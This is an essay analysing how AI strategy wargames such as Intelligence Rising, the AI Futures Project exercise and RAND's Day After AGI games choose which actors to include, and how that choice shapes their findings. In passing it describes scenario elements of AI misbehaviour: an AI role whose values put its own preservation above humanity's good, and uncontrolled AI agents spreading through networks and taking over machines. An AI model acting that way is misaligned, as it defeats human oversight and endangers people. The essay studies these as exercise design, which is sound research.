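# How the choice of actors in AI strategy wargames shapes their conclusions

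## What AI strategy wargames are and who appears in them

An AI strategy wargame is an exercise in which people play organisations that make decisions about advanced artificial intelligence, and then face the consequences of their choices. One person might play the US President, another the chief executive of an AI company, and another the Chinese leadership. Over a few hours they bargain, fund research, regulate and keep secrets from each other. The term also covers tabletop exercises and seminar games, some of which are more like a chaired committee meeting than a board game. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) defines a wargame in general as having human players, a scenario, and rules that bind the players.

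Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, trace the method from the Prussian military of the late 18th century to its later use in diplomacy, nuclear escalation, business and medicine. They justify using it for AI with five conditions drawn from earlier writing on role-play and forecasting: key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, nobody has a good list of the available choices, many complex organisations may have to work together, large changes are likely, and the decision makers are in conflict. Three of these conditions concern who is involved, so choosing a game over a lone analyst's forecast on these grounds means assuming that the designer can identify the parties whose decisions matter. Avin and colleagues call it an open research question which organisations and roles will matter for AI. Their own candidates include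 governments, companies, militaries, artists, environmentalists, criminals and ordinary citizens, too many for one game.

### How a game runs

People who write about these games tend to use "player" both for an actor such as China and for the person who plays it, so it helps to separate the terms. An actor is a person, organisation, public or AI system that can affect the outcome in the real world. A role is an actor as it appears in the game, with the powers, information and goals that the designer gives it. A player is the person or language model that makes a role's decisions. The actor list is the designer's decision about which actors people play, which the organisers script, which they reduce to a number and which they leave out. Aggregation is the use of one role or number to represent several actors with different interests, such as a single seat for "the AI industry".

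A session opens with role briefs, which are written instructions on each role's goals, knowledge and abilities. Intelligence Rising, the game that Avin and colleagues describe, has one sheet for each organisation and one for each character. In the game's early days, the facilitator, who runs the game, sometimes spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player beforehand to develop the role.

In those early games, each turn represented one or two years. Teams negotiated, chose private actions, chose public ones, and then heard from the facilitator how the world had changed. Players were told to pursue their role's goals within real-world constraints, but not to be too cautious. About one action in ten was supposed to be something they gave only a 10% chance.

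Adjudication is the process of deciding whether a player's move works. It can rely on rules, dice or the facilitator's judgement, and in games with more staff a group called the white cell does it. Organisers can also advance the story with an inject, which is a scripted event or piece of news. Adjudication and injects both let organisers decide how actors without a player behave. For example, if a president signs an emergency order and nobody plays Congress or the courts, the facilitator decides whether anyone blocks it, perhaps without noticing that they are making a decision. Avin and colleagues found that outcomes in their free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", meaning their picture of how AI, companies and governments behave.

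A debrief usually follows the game. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator reveals whatever was hidden, and players record what surprised them and where they disagreed with the adjudication. Avin and colleagues regard this as a check on the facilitator's biases and gaps. The organisers may then write an after-action report describing what happened and what they conclude from it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works at RAND, a US policy research organisation. A notetaker records the discussion. Analysts who watched the session later go through the notes from several runs, looking for the issues that decisions depended on and for the capabilities and "playbooks" (prepared response plans) that players wanted. Policymakers therefore receive an analyst's interpretation of notes on a conversation among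 people playing officials.

### Three designs

Intelligence Rising began as a free-form game in 2018. *Intelligence Rising*, a description by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, credits the idea to the centre's Shahar Avin, who had joined a three-person AI role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute the year before. At first, players could choose their own roles. Over more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 people each, they played government departments, companies in several sectors, advocacy groups, think tanks, and bodies such as the EU and the UN. One game had three players, as presidents of the United States, China and the EU.

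The structured version that Avin and colleagues published in 2020 has fixed rules and a smaller cast of eight roles in four organisations: a president and a defence chief for each of the United States and China, and a chief executive and a head of the AI lab for each of Alphabet and Tencent. Every turn, each organisation divides a limited stock of AI "talent" between research and products, openly or in secret, and rolls one die for each unit of talent it commits to a project. Success moves the organisation along a technology tree, a chart on which earlier technologies unlock later ones. A single number called "world chaos" represents global instability, including the various harms that AI brings to society.

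The free-form games had covered so many scenarios that the designers struggled to see patterns in them, which was one reason for switching to fixed rules. According to CSER, the fixed rules also made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully and required less expertise from the facilitator. But the change removed advocacy groups and international bodies as actors.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the later form of the game, which has four teams (two states and two technology companies). Each team takes two policy actions a turn, alongside the technology tree and a running record of its "powers". A round represents two years, and a session often covers ten to fourteen years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) gives OpenAI and DeepSeek as examples of the companies and puts the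 playing time at four to five hours. When more people turn up, the organisers can add Google or another technology company, but a third government or a regulator still has no team.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its exercise on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a dated scenario in which AI systems take over more and more of AI research and surpass humans at every task in 2027. The exercise borrows that pace of progress and lets participants choose what happens around it. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen people. Participants played the US President and the President's chief of staff, one man played the entire AI safety ecosystem, and Adler played the AI itself.

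Each round in that game lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. The AI's abilities grew every round on the forecast's schedule, while a dice roll set its values. The roll gave Adler a character that was not evil but had to choose its own preservation over the good of humanity if the two conflicted. This one role therefore combines the forecast's schedule, a dice roll and the human player's plans. The project's recruitment post, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, lists the President, China and the chief executive of the leading AI company as typical roles, and some runs also include Europe. The post proposes an online version in which language models could play everyone except the user.

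RAND's Day After AGI games are the shortest of the three. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Ten to 16 people play two turns in two hours, with no preparation. In most of the published runs, they play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security, and the facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their post, such as one at the Treasury or the State Department, but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. An expert briefs them, they discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and they recommend a way forward to the President, whom nobody plays.

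In the first turn of the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack through vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading through networks worldwide. The organisers write both turns beforehand, so there is little to adjudicate, and the culprit is the same whatever the committee recommends in turn one. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a game with the same structure, in which the committee is told about a Chinese crash programme to build AGI and an American company that says it already has AGI.

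RAND has more recently varied the players and their roles. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran the method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Groups of 15 to 20 officials all played members of a national Cabinet. The larger change is a scenario in which players take the roles of business and civil society leaders, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026).

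AI strategy wargaming has produced a respectable number of games for such a young field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 Intelligence Rising games between September 2020 and July 2024, a little under one a month. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in autumn 2025, with more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 27 player-hours a run, or 13 to 14 people for two hours, which fits the stated format. A later, undated RAND page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, mentions hundreds of simulations.

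The published findings each rest on far fewer runs. Robot Insurgency was run four times and Two Moonshots six. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario about an AI-generated virus. Even forty games with the same four teams can show only whether a result depends on who played, not whether it depends on the choice of teams, because only the players change from game to game.

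### Who has a seat

The table compares the three actor lists. The Intelligence Rising list is based on the structured game, and the RAND list on the runs with a US committee. "Absent" means the actor has no role, script or number of its own in the published descriptions, though a facilitator may still bring it up.

| Actor | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project exercise | RAND Day After AGI |
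|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Played, as one team | Played: the President, sometimes with a chief of staff | Played, by the whole table except the facilitator's staff |
| Chinese government | Played, as one team | Played, as one role | Scripted, through news and intelligence |
| Other governments | Absent | Europe played in some runs, others absent | Scripted where the scenario needs them |
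| AI companies | Played: two teams, a third if numbers allow | Played, through chief executives | Scripted |
| The AI system | Reduced to a technology tree and dice | Played, with values from dice and abilities from a schedule | Scripted |
| AI safety community | Absent | Played, by one person in Adler's game | Absent |
| The public | Reduced to a number, "world chaos", in the 2020 version | Absent | Absent, though players may discuss it |
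| Courts and legislatures | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The US executive is the only actor that people play in all three designs, but the designs differ considerably in how finely they divide it. Intelligence Rising gives the United States one team, where at most a couple of people have to agree on a decision. A RAND game splits the same government into a dozen roles, so a dispute between the Treasury and the Pentagon can take up a whole turn. Actors outside that government are scripted rather than played by people.

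This limits what each design can find out. Players in the Robot Insurgency runs judged that a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Their judgment suggests what American officials and analysts would want to try, but the runs could not explore whether Beijing would agree, or on what terms, because no one in the room could turn the offer down. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise include someone who can refuse, but neither would reveal much about whether the US government could settle on such an offer.

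The bottom rows show that none of the three designs gives legislatures or courts a seat, and that the public is represented by a number at most. This is easier to defend in a game about a week-long crisis than in one that covers ten to fourteen years, over which the United States would hold several elections. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators of Intelligence Rising, told Axios that who holds power in Washington tends to be among the biggest variables in the game, but the voters who decide that have no team.

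### What the games are for

How much an absence matters depends on what the organisers want from the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a scheme by Elizabeth Bartels, a wargaming researcher at RAND, who sorts policy games by four purposes:

- System exploration: people with different knowledge work through a problem together, so that the designers can map its parts and how they connect.
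- Alternative conditions: the designers run the game under different conditions and compare what players do.
- Innovation: players look for options that nobody has yet proposed.
- Evaluation: players put a specific plan through its paces, and the designers judge how well it holds up.

RAND's games mostly serve system exploration. Smith and colleagues present gaming as a way to learn how a problem is structured and which factors matter when the relationships are still unknown. Their lists of capabilities and playbooks that players wished for are closer to innovation. They leave evaluation for later, planning to judge which policies are best only after they have run a single scenario enough times to look for trends.

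Intelligence Rising also explores a system, but over a longer period and with rivals who can respond. In the free-form years, its designers changed the roles from game to game to see which storylines emerged. This loosely resembles an alternative-conditions study, but the players and the scenario changed too, so the games can't be properly compared. The AI Futures exercise also mainly explores a system, but its dice give the AI different values in different runs, and its organisers have tried variants with an unusually worried US or Chinese government. Sorting the runs by those differences would make a real alternative-conditions study if there were enough runs and the rest of the game stayed the same. As their organisers describe them, none of the three designs is meant to evaluate a fixed plan.

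Bartels advises officials who commission games, in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, that broad, open questions tend to yield areas for further analysis, while more focused ones often yield hypotheses. Anyone who wants a number should use another method. That caution also applies to counts from these exercises. If a race between companies breaks out in most sessions of a game, that share describes the game and should not be read as the probability of a real race.

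All four of those purposes are analytic, meaning that somebody hopes to learn about a policy problem, but many games exist mainly to teach their players. A wargaming article in Lawfare lists teaching as an application separate from exploration and analysis, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Intelligence Rising is mainly for teaching. CSER lists three functions for the game: making radically transformative AI feel plausible to policy teams and students, passing on key lessons from the AI governance literature, and helping researchers study how such audiences think about the subject. The third function is research on the players rather than on how Washington or Alphabet would behave.

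Readers sometimes confuse the two. Axios opened its article by writing that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. This is somewhat circular, because a game that exists partly to teach the literature's lessons will probably produce sessions that agree with them, so their agreement is little extra evidence for those lessons.

The other two designs also mix teaching and analysis. The AI Futures Project hopes that millions of people will eventually play its online version and understand the dynamics of rapid AI progress. The same exercise was an input to *AI 2027*, which states that its goal is predictive accuracy. Girven says RAND's games aim for preparedness rather than prediction, but also calls the runs a growing empirical base on how humans reason about AGI policy.

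A crude actor list may do no harm in a game used for teaching. A student playing a chief executive can see from a single "world chaos" number that products have side effects, and a more faithful model of public opinion might only slow the session down. But the game cannot then serve as evidence about how publics react to AI, because its designers decided that in advance. Unlike a good classroom exercise, a game used for analysis needs validation, which is evidence that its findings hold for the real situation it represents.

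A result from the European exercises can be sound for the first use but doubtful for the second. The Cabinets faced criminals who were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had state backing and funding. Shamir and colleagues report that the governments had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share, and they suggest using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more. This lesson is useful to officials because it makes them ask what they could demand of a real company. But every participant played on the government side, and the organisers' script determined how much the developer would share. A player in the developer's role, with a reputation and a state contract to protect, might have shared much more, or sought legal advice instead.

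## How an actor list becomes a finding

The script for FlowGPT's developer came back as a lesson about depending on developers, and something similar can happen with any actor that nobody plays. The argument runs as follows:

1. The outcome of a game comes from the players' moves and from adjudication.
2. An actor without a player does only what the organisers decide.
3. So whatever the game shows about that actor restates the design.
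4. What the game shows about the other actors depends on whom they could bargain with, fear or blame.

If this argument is right, leaving out one actor can change the findings about all the others. Most of the argument is close to true by definition, though its wording needs some repair. But the claim about the other actors could be false, and there is some evidence against it.

### Testing the premises

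The first premise should include the scenario, along with players' moves and adjudication, among the things that go into an outcome. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, divide a game's story into a "presented narrative", which the designers write, and a "constructed narrative", which the players build through what they say and do. In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, the scenario largely determines the outcome, since the second turn opens with the same news whatever the committee recommended. Adding the scenario makes the argument stronger, because the organisers write that as well.

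Organisers contribute more through adjudication in some games than in others. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, contrasts two methods from his time running the wargaming department at the US Naval War College. In a rigidly assessed game, umpires apply fixed rules and results tables and accept whatever outcome these produce. In a freely assessed game, umpires use their judgement, and they sometimes start from the situation the sponsors need next and work backwards to events that could have produced it. Rubel thinks free assessment can still expose relationships and flaws in a plan, but can't show "who would win".

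In Intelligence Rising, dice and a technology tree govern research, but the facilitator rules on open-ended policy actions, which make up most of the decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed somewhat in their rulings, for example on a government's attempt to nationalise a company or on how safe an advanced AI system was. These rulings matter a great deal because the game is about who controls AI and whether it goes wrong.

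Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that common adjudication methods become unreliable on novel problems, where there is little experience or data. One reason is that designers wrongly treat adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are "dominant players". Downes-Martin's examples are information warfare and regional nuclear conflict, but advanced AI fits the description at least as well. If this is right, the adjudicator, who answers for every absent actor, may also be the most powerful player in the room. Downes-Martin also criticizes designers for making the players' decisions the main output of the game. This seems to imply that an after-action report should cover the adjudicator's decisions too.

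An actor without a player does only what the organisers decide. This is also largely true of an actor played by the organisers' own staff under pressure from the game's directors. In 2000, the Naval War College's annual Global War Game put American commanders on the brink of a war in which they had to decide very fast to avoid catastrophic casualties. The organisers kept the national command, meaning the leaders above those commanders, for themselves and gave it to a small cell of experts. The game's directors pressed the cell for quick, aggressive decisions, which let the commanders strike first and win an overwhelming victory. The official report then praised the speed that computer networks had given the commanders. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the national command was so unrealistic that it invalidated this conclusion.

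The same case is good evidence for the premise about the other actors. The finding Rubel rejected concerned commanders and their networks, not national leaders. A president who hesitated or wanted to consult allies first might have eliminated the advantage of fast communications. Rubel adds that free play at the strategic level tends to constrain or disrupt the play below it, which is one reason few games include both in detail.

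"Restates the design" is a little too strong when the organisers represent an actor with a rule rather than a script. Rules can interact in ways their author did not foresee, and a game, like a computer model, can reveal the consequences. But play cannot show that the rule itself is wrong, so evidence for the rule has to come from outside the game.

Perla and McGrady describe what happens when that evidence is weak. In June 2001, former governors and senior health and security figures played Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack on the United States, with former senator Sam Nunn as the President. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which made the outbreak virtually unstoppable. Perla and McGrady consider this rate much too high. Nunn later told Congress that the country was unprepared and that the members of the simulated National Security Council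 had been "desperate". Their desperation was real, and it was a reaction to the assumed rate. A virus is not an actor in the sense used here, but the rate fixed its behaviour before the game began, as happens with an unplayed actor. Only epidemiology could have settled the right rate, and the designers knew the choice was hard because too low a rate could also have misled people.

The evidence against the premise about the other actors comes from Intelligence Rising. In the game's free-form years, its designers tried many additional teams. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, actors that could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had very few actions available and tended not to change the game's course or outcome significantly. The designers think this is because power over AI is concentrated in a few companies and the states that govern them, and that a handful of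 roles can therefore produce a fairly plausible story. They still think a larger wargame with many more actors would be prudent where resources allow.

When an advocacy group or a UN body achieves little in a game, that should lower confidence that every missing actor matters. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because in a free-form game the facilitator decides what such actors can achieve, so the result may partly reflect the facilitator's view of who has power. An extra actor could also change what the companies promise, or who pays for safety research, without changing who wins the race. Most additional roles would probably change little and a few would change a lot, but it is hard to tell which without trying them.

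### Objections

Designers of free-form games can reply that players can bring in absent actors themselves. In Intelligence Rising, Alphabet might open research centres in Europe and Africa, although neither has a team. Congress and the courts have no teams either, but they can still affect the game. When the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require a check on internal stability, which represents opposition in Congress, or a contest of "soft power", which represents the company's legal challenge.

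However, they affect the game only through a threshold and a die roll. Rubel argues that dice can't simulate the parts of reality that a game doesn't model: "A roll of the dice is simply that." Players also have a motive to be selective about whom they involve. A team that wants to nationalise a company is unlikely to use one of its two policy actions per turn to ask Congress for objections, though the real Congress can object without being asked.

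Players may also fail to notice who is missing. Perla and McGrady warn of a "sanitary fantasy", in which designers assume that nothing will go wrong and nobody will misbehave. Someone designing a game about the Iraq war would include alliances, insurgents and public services, but probably not American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which changed how the Arab world saw the United States. Perla and McGrady consider such omissions much harder to detect than factual mistakes. A team that freely plays the enemy can help, but its members have their own worldview, and everyone at the table may share the designer's blind spot.

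Teams can also merge or create new bodies, so the actor list is not fixed once play begins. Avin and colleagues saw players create new organisations in the early games. In the later ones, American companies set up joint bodies for AI safety, and governments formed partnerships with companies or took them over. The initial teams therefore don't determine how power is organised at the end. But existing players run the new bodies, and they usually still have their original team's interests to look after. If the US government and Alphabet create a safety institute, no new player joins whose job is to criticise them both. A merger reduces the number of independent decision makers.

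The most common defence of wargames is that they offer insights, not predictions. For some purposes, this is a good defence. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped to run crisis games for US officials during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody, however clever, can list the things that would never occur to them. Avin and colleagues make a similar point about AI: a lone expert finds it too difficult to think beyond "linear views of reality". Other participants can supply what the expert missed. A poor actor list makes new ideas rarer, but an option that nobody had considered is worth having even if half the important actors were absent from the game.

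Rubel gives an example from the Japanese navy's war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding the island. The planners, whose whole plan relied on surprise, seem to have ignored the question. It was an excellent question, regardless of how realistic the rest of the game was.

The defence fails for claims about what usually happens or what causes what. Rubel calls a similar saying, that wargames produce "insights, not proofs", correct as far as it goes but underdeveloped. He describes a game's knowledge as "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and some potential causal links. He accepts that a wargame can never be truly predictive, but argues that any knowledge that helps someone make a better decision is predictive to that extent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues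 conclude from their games that cooperation is hard and "usually only achieved through top down intervention", such as nationalisation, and they recommend that governments assess nationalisation early so they don't have to do it in a hurry. An official who follows this advice is relying on a claim about how companies and governments will behave, even if no one calls it a prediction.

Repeating the game doesn't solve the problem either. Rubel imagines two naval games in which several ships of the same class are sunk, which makes the class look vulnerable. In one game, the umpires carefully assess the ships' defences, but in the other they sink ships on purpose to see how the command system handles the reports. Adding up the losses from both would be a mistake. Rubel advises combining what different games reveal about a problem without attaching significance to how often something happened.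 With Intelligence Rising, the worry is that the same teams and rules could produce the same storyline 43 times.

### Sorting the twelve storylines

Rubel wants analysts to trace each event in a game back to the player decisions and umpire rulings that produced it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues make this unusually easy in their February 2025 paper in the journal *Futures*, which lists twelve recurring storylines with the game elements behind them. The three facilitators, who had also helped design the game, each wrote down what they remembered and then grouped their answers in a session led by a fourth colleague. Written records were available for 17 of the 43 games.

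A useful test is whether each storyline could have failed to appear under the rules and with the same teams. If it had to appear, seeing it in play adds nothing to what the designers already believed. The facilitators did not sort their storylines this way, and some of the answers in the last column are debatable.

| Storyline | Game elements behind it | Could it have failed to appear? |
|---|---|---|
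| 1. Espionage and cyberwarfare are widespread | Cyber power, secret actions, cyberweapons on the technology tree, victory conditions | Yes, but the rules reward it |
| 2. Several teams reach the most advanced AI at once | Research progress, victory conditions, a safety check for each team | Yes, but public breakthroughs make it likely |
| 3. Technology companies race | Research capacity and progress, victory conditions | Yes, but the rules reward it |
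| 4. The losing side attacks the leader | Victory conditions; soft, hard and cyber power | Yes, but the rules reward it |
| 5. Blocs form along national lines | Teams for two governments and for companies from their countries | Yes, but few other blocs were possible |
| 6. Taiwan comes up but doesn't decide the game | Hard power, computing resources | Players choose whether it comes up; the facilitator has a large say in how much it matters |
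| 7. Cooperation is hard and usually comes from the top | Extra checks on US nationalisation, an optional check for treaty defections | Partly: players choose whether to defect, but the checks hold back the US government |
| 8. Government policy is slow and instability grows | Harms from new AI products, global stability score | Only if governments act early |
| 9. US elections disrupt long-term strategy | An election roll every two turns | The elections, no; the disruption, yes |
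| 10. The US government and companies bargain over autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons on the technology tree | Yes |
| 11. Teams gather talent, data and computing power | Research capacity | Barely, since research depends on them |
| 12. Supply chain disruptions slow AI but don't stop it | Free-form actions that reduce research capacity | Players choose whether to disrupt supply; the facilitator decides the effect |

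The storyline about slow governments is the clearest case of a design choice reappearing as a finding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early. They also set technological progress to run faster than their own median forecasts, so that players would realise change might come sooner than they expected. Global stability typically starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. One of the five insights that the facilitators say policymakers need to hear is that states and the public will constantly be catching up with the last generation of AI.

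That may well be true. The facilitators cite the slow regulation of cars and social media, and they report that their exaggerated pace of progress proved more accurate than the pace they had actually expected. But this evidence comes from outside the game. The game itself shows only that people on the government teams could have acted early and usually did not. Even that is hard to interpret, because each of those teams had only two policy actions to deal with a growing number of problems.

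The US team faces an election roll every two turns, or four years, while the facilitators list no similar source of upheaval for China. They then observe that China acts more consistently than the United States, but some of that difference must come from the election roll. Players decide what a new president does with existing agreements, so the finding that a change from a Democrat to a Republican often destroys trust could have been different. It reflects how these players imagine Republicans, and the facilitators note that the portrayals varied a lot.

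Nationalisation is similar. The facilitators report that China can take over its AI companies more easily than the United States can, and that this often gives it an advantage. But this difference was built into the adjudication before play began, because the extra checks apply to the American attempts. The facilitators may be right about both political systems, and a lucky roll could still let the US team succeed.

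The storylines about espionage, races, attacks on the leader and resource hoarding are more open, because players could decline to do any of these things. But the rules reward all of them, so their frequency mainly shows that players respond to incentives, which few people doubted. These storylines are informative about the real world only to the extent that real companies and governments face the same incentives.

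National blocs are a harder case. The facilitators presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, and nobody told them to work together. Avin and colleagues had also seen stable alliances between governments in earlier games. Four teams can split into two pairs in three ways, and only one of those follows nationality, so chance does not explain why that split appears regularly. Players evidently believe that a technology company will side with its own government over that government's rival.

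The storyline passes the test, but it supports a much more modest claim than its title suggests. It doesn't show that AI will divide the world into an American bloc and a Chinese one, because every government and company in the game was American or Chinese. No third government could offer a company better terms, and no company had a reason to stay neutral, so the only large alternatives were an alliance across the Pacific or no blocs at all.

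The best-supported result comes from the facilitators' discussion, not the twelve storylines. No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI, the most advanced kind in the game, because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator had explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost all the games. One cautious team would have broken the pattern. Many players knew about AI safety and had spent the game talking about its importance, so their backgrounds should, if anything, have made a delay more likely. The facilitators' records were patchy, but this matters less here than for claims that something happened "often", because the facilitators would probably have remembered an exception.

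Even so, the result depends on the situation the team faced. Rubel observes that players tend to be more aggressive than real decision makers, partly because a game has a fixed end and they needn't provide for a "tomorrow". Deployment usually comes in the last turn, when a team that waits may simply lose, and there is no regulator who could make the other company wait too. In some games, players paused development earlier, before reaching human-level AI. Those games often ended better, though the facilitators suspect that such caution is less realistic. The refusal to delay is therefore good evidence about players who face a rival on the final turn. To learn whether players would also refuse with years still to play, or with an authority that could hold back both companies, the designers would have to change the ending or add a role.

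## Actors left out: start-ups, publics, courts and smaller states

Intelligence Rising has no regulator who could make both companies wait. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic gap, which is that only large technology firms had company teams even though start-ups led the field at the time. The designers chose Microsoft for one of these teams largely because it had invested in OpenAI. In the game, start-ups appeared as "shock events", injects that the teams can react to but can't negotiate with.

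Microsoft was a reasonable stand-in for some purposes, such as showing who could pay for large amounts of computing power. But an investor and the company it funds can have different interests. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and almost all of the company's employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, which he did within a week. A player who runs Microsoft and treats OpenAI as Microsoft's own lab would never face such a revolt.

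The gap also affects what the game can show about nationalisation, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues want governments to assess early. If the United States has only one company team, a US government that takes it over controls all of the country's frontier AI development. In reality, researchers who dislike the new management could leave and start another company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. This suggests the game makes nationalisation look more effective than it would be. But a start-up that rents its computing power and depends on a few investors may be easier to pressure than Microsoft. It's hard to say which effect would be larger.

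The designers seem to have since included start-ups, as Axios' examples of company teams in 2025 were OpenAI and DeepSeek. But they did so after start-ups had taken the lead, and they could again leave out actors that later become important. Choosing the actors at the start of a game that covers ten to fourteen years amounts to forecasting who will matter at the end. A ten-year game designed in 2014 could not have included an OpenAI team, because OpenAI was founded in 2015.

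### What counts as an omission

Designers omit an actor when they give it no player, script, rule or number to represent its choices. RAND gives China no player but includes it through scripted news and intelligence, so an expert on China can read the script and object if it has Beijing launch a crash programme. Designers who use a "world chaos" score also take a view, however crude, of how the public reacts. An omission is harder to criticise because the designers have not written down an assumption that others can dispute.

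By this definition, start-ups were scripted in the sessions where a facilitator used a shock event and omitted in the others.

Every game omits nearly everyone, so most omissions must be harmless. A workable test for a harmful omission is whether the absent actor could change the outcome by blocking, funding, leaking, suing, striking or defecting without any player's permission. A few engineers with access to a model's files may pass this test, but an advisory body that can only publish recommendations usually fails it.

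"The outcome" must mean the particular result the organisers report, because leaving out an actor can invalidate one finding without affecting another. The actor must also be able to act within the time the game covers. The table applies the test to a crisis lasting about a week, as in Robot Insurgency, and to a game as long as Intelligence Rising. Its entries are judgement calls.

| Missing actor | What it could do | In a week-long crisis | Over ten to fourteen years |
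|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | Build a leading model, hire away staff, change backers | Little, unless their own AI is involved | Could overtake every company with a team |
| The public | Panic, disconnect devices, strike, vote | A lot, within hours | A lot, mainly through elections and strikes |
| Owners of networks and infrastructure | Refuse or delay a shutdown, withhold information | Could decide whether the response works | Moderate |
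| Courts | Suspend an order, hear a company's lawsuit | An emergency ruling at most | Could decide whether a government may punish or take over a company |
| Legislatures | Provide or refuse money, change the law | Little | A lot |
| Smaller states | Refuse access to networks, withhold equipment, build coalitions | Matters if the response has to be global | Large for a few states, small for most |

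The test can't tell a designer how likely any of these moves is. It can identify the omissions that need a reason. (An AI system without a player would pass it easily, at least in scenarios where the AI acts on its own.)

### The public and the companies in RAND's games

The four Robot Insurgency runs give some idea of what happens when a wargame leaves out an actor. Smith and colleagues note that all four groups discussed who was behind the cyberattack, whether more attacks would follow, and whether the government could shut down the vulnerable machines. Only two groups chose to discuss how the public would respond.

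By the second turn, AI agents are taking over factories, so it seems clear that the public could change the outcome. The two groups that discussed the public agreed. In the first turn, they mostly wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their preferred response. In the second, they considered how people might defend themselves against the AI without waiting for the government.

The other two groups may have overlooked the public because nobody represented it, but the organisers' questions explain the omission at least as well. The organisers asked players whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent further attacks, and every group discussed those subjects. A question about public reaction might have worked just as well as a seat for the public. The players also differed between runs. One group consisted of eleven current or former government principals and staff, while another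 had nine junior analysts among its twelve members. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs as well. Four runs are too few to separate these causes, but the public came up only if a player thought of it, which happened in two of them.

The absence of companies probably matters more. All four groups wanted to shut down infected vehicles, robots and other machines, but recognised that the government was poorly equipped to do it. They would need help from the companies that build, sell and operate such systems, some of them foreign. They would also need information from the owners of the affected networks, and perhaps AI experts from private labs.

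Players identified these missing actors themselves, which counts in the format's favour, but they couldn't find out what the companies would ask for in return. A carmaker told to disable every vehicle it has sold might want compensation, legal protection or proof that its cars were infected, and might spend two days arguing about it. Smith and colleagues list targeted shutdown in partnership with companies as one capability. The runs are good evidence that officials would want this, but they reveal almost nothing about how quickly officials could get it. Two of the groups also discussed security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into so many products. A civil liberties organisation or a manufacturer would presumably have pressed those concerns much harder.

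*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) combines RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario, which goes beyond government roles, with another called Economic Crisis. It draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, with participants from government, business and civil society. The top concerns are quite different from those in the government-only games.

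| Games | Roles | Crisis in the scenario | First takeaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots, six runs | Advisers to the US President | A Chinese crash programme and an American company's claim to have AGI | The need to judge whether technical claims about AI are true |
| Robot Insurgency, four runs | Advisers to the US President | A cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents | The need to find out who carried out the attack |
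| Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society, 26 games together | Business and civil society leaders in at least one of the scenarios | Economic and social disruption | Job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets |

Players in nearly all of the 26 games warned that AGI could rapidly displace entire categories of workers. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. None of the main takeaways from Predd and colleagues' Two Moonshots games concerns jobs, although a machine that can do almost any intellectual task would threaten them. The players in those games debated how to remove bottlenecks that slow AI companies, and they often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also wanted to give AI labs access to sensitive or even classified data.

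The table is weaker evidence that the roles shape the findings than it appears, because the crises offer a simpler explanation. In every row, the first takeaway follows closely from the crisis that the organisers wrote. People who are told about an economic collapse will talk about jobs, whether they are playing a union leader or the Treasury Secretary. The prompts and the participants changed too. RAND also asks some groups to draw on their own experience instead of playing an official, so a business executive's opinion may reflect their career more than their role. Because the 26 games cover two scenarios, a combined result can't show what the business and civil society roles added.

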